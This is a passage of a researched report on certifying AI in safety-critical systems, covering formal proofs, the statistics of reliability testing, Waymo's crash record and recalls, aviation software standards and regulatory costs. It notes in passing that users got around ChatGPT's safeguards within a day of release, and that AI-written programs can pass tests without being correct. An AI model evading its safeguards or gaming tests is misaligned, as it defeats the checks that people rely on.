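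The certified probabilities also depend on the data. In the two-variable tests, Casablanca and colleagues certified safety only for the behaviour estimated from 1,000 samples, without allowing for sampling error. LUCID can include such an allowance, which would lower the probabilities further. The theory also assumes that transitions start from independent, randomly chosen states across the whole region, so engineers collecting data from a real drone would have to start some flights in dangerous positions.

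LUCID also assumes that sensors measure the full state, so it doesn't solve the camera problem. The overtaking car example needed a grid with 70 points in each of three variables, or 343,000 points in total. With six variables, 70 points in each would make nearly 120 billion.

### One world model for the whole system

Dalrymple and colleagues want one guarantee for the AI system together with its hardware and other software, rather than separate proofs about each part that are joined afterward. A verifier would prove this guarantee against a single world model and a safety specification. The specification would define the acceptable level of risk, ideally chosen after public deliberation.

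They argue that testing can't replace such a guarantee. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade as theory improved. The example shows that theory can make engineering safer, but bridge builders also gained better materials, building codes and inspections, so theory doesn't explain the whole improvement.

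A single world model removes the need to match one guarantee to another, but the same difficulties arise in building the model. For the drone, it would have to describe every image the camera could produce at each position, in all light and weather. Dalrymple expected in 2023 that people would eventually build models covering all the physical and social conditions on which human well-being depends. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible even for the images of one landing pad. If the modelers are cautious and allow for almost any image, no useful controller will pass the check.

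ARIA planned to test the approach on physical systems. Nine teams began work in April 2025 on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA later cancelled the next funding round for such applications, but the existing projects continue to their planned end. The £59 million programme that Ammann now directs has moved its main applications to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects to prove that production software and hardware are secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* lists the programme's latest call, which offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and has a deadline of 31 October 2026.

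Ammann gives two reasons for the wider change of course: AI is progressing rapidly, and governments now seem less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its theorists are still developing a common modelling language, which is meant to support supermartingales as one kind of certificate. But a cybersecurity project can succeed without solving the camera-and-controller problem, so its success would be weak evidence that the approach works for learned perception.

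### Is new mathematics what is missing?

Sceptics say developers mainly lack specifications and data, and the drone example partly supports this view. The supermartingale argument already covers the camera and controller together, provided engineers can put an upper limit on the miss rate in every situation. They could get closer to such a limit by collecting images in more kinds of weather, or depend less on the camera by putting a radio beacon on the pad. Bensalem and colleagues add that conventional software can reach very high reliability because it has specifications, which learned components usually lack.

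The drone's specification, to stay within half a metre of the pad, is clear, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do with a shadowed image. More data can't fully settle this either, because no finite sample contains every image. Engineers would have to assume something about how images vary and prove that the network correctly handles every image that fits the assumption. Choosing the assumption takes knowledge of cameras and weather. The proof is a mathematical problem, which verifiers can so far solve only for small sets of images or for those that an image generator produces.

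Hardness results are another reason for doubt. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and checking ReLU Lyapunov functions is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every system. But engineers need a proof only for the system they are building, and they can design it to be easy to verify, as Shi and colleagues did with their simulated drone. Dalrymple conceded that full verification may be impossible for AI without a fixed task. He suggested using such AI to write specifications and certifiable solutions for particular problems. A power-grid controller produced this way could have a guarantee, but the guarantee would not cover the model that wrote it.

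The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich uses the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that a proof establishes safety only to the extent that its assumptions are true. A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{assumptions false}) + P(\text{failure} \mid \text{assumptions true})$$

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of failure is at most $10^{-6}$, but engineers are only 99 percent sure of its assumptions. They can then conclude only that the probability of failure is below about 1 percent. Tightening the proof's bound to $10^{-9}$ would make almost no difference.

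Supporters of formal proof largely accept this. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proving becomes easier, and plans tools to help people examine both. Other tools would compare a system's observations with its world model during operation and raise an alarm if they disagreed. A proof at least requires engineers to write down their assumptions, which makes them easier to test. Ordinary testing also relies on assumptions, such as that future conditions will resemble past ones, but engineers often leave these unstated.

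Finally, AI may soon do most of the proving. ARIA expected this when it stopped funding specialised models. In ARIA's interview about that decision, Dalrymple suggested that AI companies could train their models on the programme's open-source tools, because a proof must cover every case and so is harder to fake than a program that only has to pass some tests. Vibecheck, a verifier written by AI, has already shown how much known techniques can achieve with AI's help.

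AI could do much of the work that Ghasemi and colleagues found hardest, since a program can propose thousands of contracts and a small checker can reject the bad ones. It might also find better theorems for combining guarantees. But engineers would still have to measure how often shadows fall across the drone's landing pads and how the network's errors cluster when shadows are present.

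## How much testing would show that failures are rare

Engineers can calculate in advance how many tests they need to show that a system rarely fails. The calculation treats the system as a black box, so it is the same for a neural network, a hand-written program and a human driver.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails in each independent trial with probability $p$. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $p$, engineers need so many trials that a system with a rate of $p$ would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

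$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds for small $p$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 percent. The requirement rises to about $4.7/p$ trials with one failure and $7.8/p$ with three.

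In aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in $10^9$ flight hours. Under the rule, showing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made this argument about conventional software. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single unit would run an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure.

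They also considered two ways to reduce the testing needed. Engineers could plot how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extrapolate the curve. For six test programs, the curve implied that the last bug they needed to fix would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Testing faster than real time helps systems that make few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing, but a flight-control computer with ten inputs a second still needs more than a million years. Someone must also determine whether each answer was right, which for the drone's camera means knowing the true position.

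Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Estimates of this design's failure rate assume that the versions fail independently, as in the earlier example of two sensors in fog. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would allow. A short test may miss such errors. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at $3\times10^{-8}$ per hour, over 300 times too low.

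For cars, the numbers are less extreme. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

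### What can replace some of the miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need evidence besides test drives. GlobalSpec lists simulators, accelerated tests, staged scenarios and pilot studies among the options. Each can reduce the number of test miles needed, but only by adding an assumption.

Prior evidence is the simplest to put into numbers. Suppose that after inspecting a design, engineers are 90 percent sure that it is free of a certain fault, and that the fault would cause failures at a rate of $p$. After $n$ trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

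$$\Pr(\text{fault}) = \frac{0.1\,e^{-pn}}{0.1\,e^{-pn} + 0.9}$$

Suppose that engineers inspect a system and are 90 percent sure it never fails, and that if they are wrong, it fails with probability $p$ in each trial. If they then see no failures in $n$ trials, the probability that they are wrong falls to 5 percent once $n$ reaches about $0.75/p$, a quarter of the usual $3/p$. For one failure in $10^9$ hours, that is still 85,000 years of testing. Engineers who started out 95 percent sure would need no trials at all. At such low failure rates, nearly all the confidence therefore comes from the inspection, and the claim is only as well supported as the reasons for the initial 90 or 95 percent.

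A simulator can run billions of hours, but it tests only for failures it can reproduce. If it leaves out a kind of glare that causes one failure per million real hours, a system could run for 3 billion simulated hours without a failure and still fail in real use at 1,000 times the aviation limit.

Importance sampling concentrates the tests on dangerous situations and corrects for this afterwards. Let $r(x)$ be the probability of failing in situation $x$, $f(x)$ how often the situation occurs on the road and $g(x)$ how often it occurs in the tests. Then

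$$\sum_x f(x)\,r(x) \;=\; \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,r(x)$$

so a failure in the tests counts with weight $f(x)/g(x)$. Suppose a car can fail only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, which happens once in 100,000 miles. To keep failures below one in 100 million miles, the car must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. About 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would show this, instead of 300 million miles. But if pedestrians actually step out ten times as often, the proved limit is ten times too low, and the tests are silent about any danger that nobody thought to stage.

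Developers can also count milder events that happen more often. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the software matches human drivers on injuries. This supports a conclusion about deaths only if the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for software as for people, about 1 to 70. Software that avoided minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect a lorry at high speed would have a higher ratio.

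### What Waymo's record shows

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until many of them were on the road. Many are now on the road in several American cities. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The expected and actual counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

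| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for the three serious crashes, the 95 percent upper limit is $7.8$, over 85 percent below the 58 expected. The remaining doubt is about the comparison with human drivers. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, and Waymo does not adjust for the time of day. The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow.

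The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo calculated the 2026 figures itself. Its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, which answers part of the objection about old cars.

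Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, a figure that assumes no deaths. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the 95 percent upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human rate. If one was fatal, the limit would be 1.75. The comparison is rough because the national rate covers all roads and counts deaths instead of fatal crashes.

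The 95 percent drop in serious crashes makes a drop in deaths likely, but only if the assumption about ratios holds. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. But people caused those crashes, so the simulation can't show which new kinds of crash the software might cause.

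### When the software changes

The $3/p$ rule assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the RAND calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each release.

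Suppose a release stays in use for 11 weeks while the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. Those 44 million miles are plenty for comparing injury rates, because human drivers would have about 166 injury crashes over that distance. But if no one dies, the miles show only that the release causes fewer than 6.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about six times the human rate. Including miles driven on earlier releases requires assuming that the update made nothing worse.

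In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* lists the affected software as the releases from 20 August to 5 November 2025. By then the fleet had driven tens of millions of miles. The August release may have introduced the fault, or the start of the school year may have exposed an older one, but in either case the earlier driving had shown no sign of the problem.

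Crash figures would not have quickly revealed that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, because a car that does so appears in them only if it hits someone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the investigation. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes 19 violations documented by the Austin school district, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but most of the violations came after that, and NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the fix worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

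According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a car in Austin sent a question to a remote human assistant in a later incident, on 12 January 2026. The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed a bus with its stop arms out, the agency said. Testing the driving software alone would have missed this, because the system in use also includes the people who advise it.

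Other faults appeared on roads that the crash comparison barely covers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on higher-speed roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026 after some cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injuries than human drivers and still make mistakes that few human drivers would make.

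### Certifying a black box by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning test results into a formal certificate. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a range of input changes $\varepsilon$, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. The developer must then show that the failure rate within that range is at most $\delta$. Nobody needs access to the network's weights, and every material update requires a new test.

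The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For a category such as "pedestrian", it proceeds as follows:

1. gRoMA draws a random sample of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. RoMA makes many random changes within $\varepsilon$ to each image and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class.
3. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the normal curve to estimate how often a wrong class would win.
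4. gRoMA averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality.

The certificate thus limits how often random changes make a correct answer wrong. It does not count pedestrians the network misses in the original image, so a network that missed one pedestrian in 20 could still pass. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range.

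They suggest $\delta = 10^{-9}$ with 99 percent confidence for an emergency-braking system and note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary number of images, but they don't work it out. The margin alone must be no larger than $\delta$, so

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2} \;\approx\; 2.3\times10^{18}$$

A computer that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years. Counting failures would be far more efficient. By the same reasoning as the $3/p$ rule, 4.6 billion trials without a failure, each on a new image, are enough for 99 percent confidence. The same computer could run those trials in 77 minutes, but someone would have to collect 4.6 billion labelled images of pedestrians.

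Even that would not meet the target, which Levy and Perl state per hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. If any wrong frame counted as a failure, the limit per frame would be about $10^{-14}$.

The normal curve is another weakness. A probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a score six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 changes rarely contains one beyond three or four. If one random change in a million makes the network fail, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it and may still look normally distributed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can overlook such narrow weaknesses. In tests on the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours, but those results are little evidence of its accuracy at one in a billion.

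They illustrate the procedure with the braking system but report no measurements from one. They think progress now depends on political will, not further technical invention. That is wrong for a failure-rate limit of $10^{-9}$, because the required samples would be too large to collect. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 million images, while a test with no failures requires about 4,600, which a developer could realistically collect.

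## What certifiers ask for and what it costs

Authorities approve the software that flies airliners based on records of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, rather than on billions of hours of testing. Developers can't produce all of the same records for a trained network.

### Approving ordinary aircraft software

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept the software standard DO-178C. Under this standard, engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The severity of that outcome determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that every requirement has a test.

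| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Each condition changing a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Every decision going both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |

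Suppose a drone must descend when its battery is below 20 percent and it is more than 2 metres up. A programmer writes `if battery < 20 and height > 2` and records which requirement the line serves. Testers write their tests from the requirement. The drone should descend with the battery at 15 percent and a height of 10 metres, but not if they change only the battery to 50 percent or only the height to 1 metre. These three tests exercise the line as thoroughly as Level A requires, because they show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

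The developer then measures structural coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests ran (unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set). Suppose a programmer added a line that stops the motors when the height reads exactly 999 metres, then forgot about it. No requirement mentions 999 metres, so no test is likely to run that line, and the gap in coverage reveals it. The developer must justify the line or remove it.

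None of these steps measures a failure rate, and DO-178C doesn't assign one to its software levels. Most aircraft software therefore lacks the kind of mathematical guarantee that advocates want for AI. Authorities accept the software largely because people can read the design and connect each part to a purpose.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes how machine learning breaks this process.

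The difficulties start with the requirements. Engineers can require a position estimate to be within 10 centimetres of the truth, but they can't write the detailed requirements a programmer would normally work from, such as how to tell a shadowed landing pad from a dark roof. The training data take the place of these detailed requirements.

The next step to fail is tracing the software to its requirements. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies matrices, and much the same code could recognise landing pads or cats. The weights determine which it recognises, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

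Engineers also learn less from each test of a network than from a test of ordinary code. In the battery example, 15 percent and 14 percent follow the same path through the code, so one test can cover both. Engineers can't assume the same of two photographs unless a verifier has proved that the network gives the same answer for both.

Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless, because a single image can run all of the network's code. Checking that each ReLU unit has been both on and off hardly helps, because two images could in principle achieve that for a network with 300 units while exercising only two of its $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns. An unwanted response to shadows comes from the same weights that produce the network's useful outputs, not from a forgotten line of code.

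EASA's replacement is called learning assurance. The developer has to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is adequate confidence that the network meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the objectives in EASA's guidance, which correspond roughly to the broken links:

| Evidence under DO-178C | Problem with a network | EASA's replacement |
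|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements | Training data determine the behaviour | Requirements for the data, within a stated operating domain |
| Links from code to requirements | Nobody can interpret single weights | Records linking each version to its data and training run |
| Tests based on requirements | One correct answer says little about others | Tests on independent data and a numerical bound on generalisation |
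| Structural coverage | One image can run all the code | Tests with noise, small changes and abnormal conditions |
| Checks on the installed program | Training and flight computers differ | Evidence that the transfer did not degrade the network |

For the drone, the operating domain might be daylight, wind below 5 metres a second and a pad without snow. A data requirement might specify 3,000 test images with a shadow across the pad, taken on many different days, with the true position known to within a centimetre. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the finished network. EASA also wants explanations suited to engineers and pilots, and recorded data for monitoring and accident investigations.

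The bound on generalisation is the most mathematical of these objectives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine extensive tests with theory to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs". No existing bound shows this for a neural network that processes camera images, and testing the network on fresh, labelled images gives a tighter estimate of its error rate than these bounds do.

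At moderate levels of risk, testing can supply much of the evidence for certification. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector at Level C with a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000 approaches. About 30,000 independent approaches without a failure would support that claim, and 50 aircraft making six approaches each per day could complete them in 100 days. The developers also train the network on every runway it will meet in operation, which they call healthy overfitting. This is easier than training it to recognise any runway, but the network must still handle new weather and fresh paint on the runways in its training data.

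EASA will at first accept only learned components trained by supervised learning before installation, and none at Levels A or B. It cites limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The cut-off below Level B is also near the limit of what testing can establish. The usual maximum rate for major failures is one per 100,000 flight hours, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. Demonstrating the maximum rate for hazardous failures takes 30 million failure-free hours.

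### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its detailed specifications would bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. According to Aviación al Día, the proposal covers AI that uses supervised or unsupervised learning to assist people or work with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this general framework into the rules for individual fields of aviation.

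EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules most of the final decisions for 2027, with work on some other fields continuing into 2028. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but did not list a second. In June, it had released a draft third edition of its guidance, extended to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. It took comments on the draft until 12 August.

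The matching industry standard is late. The American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. When they presented *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the FAA, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on a draft and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with worked examples and other supporting documents due in mid-2027.

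The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only up to Level C. Developers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

### What manufacturers and authorities disagree about

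EASA wrote general guidance before approving its first applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and standardise later. Manufacturers fear they will have to satisfy both approaches separately.

Behind this lies a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The FAA thinks the draft standard says too much about how developers should build a network and too little about how to evaluate the finished one. It wants developers to set requirements for six properties of the trained model and show that the installed system meets them:

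- its precision on the modelling data
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes of input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Mathematicians try to guarantee several of these. Sensitivity is another name for input stability, and a Lipschitz constant would be direct evidence of it, so better theory would fit easily into the FAA's approach. Records of data collection and labelling, which matter more in EASA's approach, depend mainly on careful engineering. They can also reveal problems that a test on similar data would miss, such as a data set with no winter images.

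EASA needs the standard in time for its own rules under the AI Act. It wants the standard to cover air traffic control as well as aircraft, and to draw on a wide range of real projects.

Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to adopt the joint standard, accept each other's findings under an existing EU–US agreement and run joint pilot projects. They do not ask for weaker evidence. They warn that duplicated work would otherwise bring "dramatically increased costs" and probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for companies that would pay those costs, and they give no figures. But duplicated work could plausibly have these effects, and a new theorem wouldn't prevent the duplication unless both authorities accepted the same proof.

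### Learned functions that have gone through the process

The clearest example is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A compact neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose a Level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a poor recommendation does little harm.

Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its training process to the FAA, and provided test results. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in a document called an issue paper. Although the network was a small part of a larger program, the FAA did not treat it more leniently.

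This case is favourable for certification because a conventional algorithm already calculates the answers, so engineers can produce as many correct examples as their computing resources allow. The drone's camera has no such source of correct answers. Agreement on how to show compliance also doesn't mean that a product has been approved and is in service.

Research projects have gone further, but only on trial systems. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) took a system called ADIMA through EASA's process. ADIMA identifies lamps connected to an aircraft's computers from how each lamp's voltage changes with current. One network flags unfamiliar devices, and another identifies the lamp's colour.

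If ADIMA gets a lamp's colour wrong, passengers might notice an odd light, but if it mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, the error could cause a fire, which counts as catastrophic. Cabin lighting is therefore Level D and emergency lighting Level A, and the emergency version needs extra, dissimilar components so that no single fault can disable it. Luettig and colleagues report that ADIMA followed EASA's development process and met key objectives, although many objectives did not apply to it.

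The required level also depends on use for a network that reads airport signs. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes how researchers first developed the network to Level D as an aid for pilots, then upgraded it to Level C with safeguards around it. If the same information steered an aircraft automatically, the level could be B or A. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) confirms that researchers have shown learned functions to be compatible with conventional assurance only up to Level C, and only for selected applications.

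Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. EASA expected to issue its first formal approvals of AI by the end of 2025. Its September 2026 paper describes guidance, draft rules and research, but mentions no approved product.

Medicine is far ahead of aviation in approving AI. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use it. One of them, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist's help. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients, in which it detected about 87 percent of the cases it was meant to find. The FDA did not require a worst-case proof or a failure rate of $10^{-9}$. No aviation authority would accept an 87 percent detection rate for a critical function, but many of the patients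 IDx-DR serves would otherwise have had no examination.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Outside aviation, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems. Where relevant, they must also protect the system against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

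The article sets no numerical limit and does not require a proof. A developer could offer a certified radius or test results as evidence of robustness. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the developer may do the assessment without an outside body.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay because the supporting standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready, and warned that this lack of readiness could significantly increase the cost of compliance. The Digital Omnibus amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendment entered into force in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. The Act applies to aircraft through EASA's rules.

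### What is known about the cost

No reliable public figure exists for the cost of certifying a learned function on an aircraft. Luettig and colleagues say certification will bring additional costs, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn about duplication, but neither group gives an estimate. The available figures are for other kinds of work.

Consultants' estimates of how much DO-178C adds to the cost of conventional, professionally developed software range from about 25 percent to more than 100 percent. The higher estimates are usually for inexperienced teams. The consultants sell help with certification, and outsiders can't check the projects behind their estimates.

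The Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act estimated that, for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost in total. A supporting study by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies estimated €29,277, or 17 percent, for a company that did none of the required work already. It also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which is more than the average system costs.

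The researchers forecast these costs with a standard formula before lawmakers had settled the requirements. The forecasts also can't be applied to aviation. The CEPS study's figure for robustness and accuracy, €10,733, would pay an engineer for a few weeks, but collecting images of a landing pad in every season takes longer than that.

| Item | Published figure | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
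| Extra cost of DO-178C | About 25% to over 100% | Weak: consultants' estimates |
| Requirements and verification under the AI Act | €9,000–14,500 per system | Weak to fair: a forecast with a stated method |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | Weak to fair: same study |
| Proof of the seL4 operating-system core | About 20 person-years | Good, but a single project from 2009 |
| Certifying a learned aircraft function | None | — |
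| Approving it again after retraining | None | — |

The cost claim therefore has a plausible mechanism but few measurements to support it. A proper test would record the hours spent certifying two versions of the same function, one learned and one conventional. The Collins project would be a good place to start, since both versions exist.

### Paying again after retraining

A certificate covers one version of a system. Retraining the network may change most of its weights, so engineers can't just inspect the altered lines as they might with ordinary code. EASA also requires an analysis of the effects whenever the computer or software that runs the network changes, and the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. The FAA plans to start with models that never change in service.

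The FDA lets developers get some changes to a device approved in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. An update that stays within the plan needs no new application.

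For example, a company might plan to retrain a scan-reading program to work with two more scanner models. The plan could require at least 90 percent sensitivity on 500 new scans from each model. If an update falls short, the company can't release it. The plan generally wouldn't cover changing the program to detect a different disease.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each new approval takes 100 days of staff time, while a plan takes 120 days to prepare and each update under it takes 20 days. Five updates then take 220 days with the plan instead of 500 without it, but a single update takes 140 instead of 100. The plan is worthwhile only if the developer expects to make more than one update and can predict what kind.

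Repeated updates also call for more test data. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a 5 percent chance of passing even though its failure rate is too high. If all of them are that bad and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the developer must limit it to 0.25 percent per version. That takes about $6/p$ trials without a failure instead of $3/p$, where $p$ is the permitted failure rate. If engineers use the results of one test to improve the next version, they also need new data, or they may fit the network to the test.

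The AI Act has a similar provision. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer specified in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not trigger a new assessment. Both arrangements limit the changes and require evidence that each one has worked, but neither guarantees that a system that keeps changing will remain stable.

### Whether proofs would save money

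Aviation authorities already accept some proofs in place of tests. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use such proofs. Airbus replaced some low-level tests with proofs for software on the A380.

A proof about a learned function could replace only part of the evidence certifiers ask for. A certified radius doesn't show whether the engineers labelled their images correctly or took enough photographs with shadows in them. A review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on a system's design each address only some certification objectives. The CEPS figures give a rough idea of how much a proof could save. Robustness and accuracy account for 37 percent of the €29,277, so a free proof that replaced all of that work would still leave almost two thirds of the cost.

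Computing is a minor part of the cost of a proof. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of computing to check one set of CIFAR-10 networks, which would cost about $2,600 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Labor costs much more, as the seL4 proof showed. For a neural network that processes camera images, engineers would first have to specify which changes of light and weather the proof should cover.

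AI could reduce the labour of writing proofs. In the September 2026 paper, EASA says that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if its output is fully and independently verified. A language model that writes proofs for a trusted checker would seem to qualify, although the checker itself would still need scrutiny.

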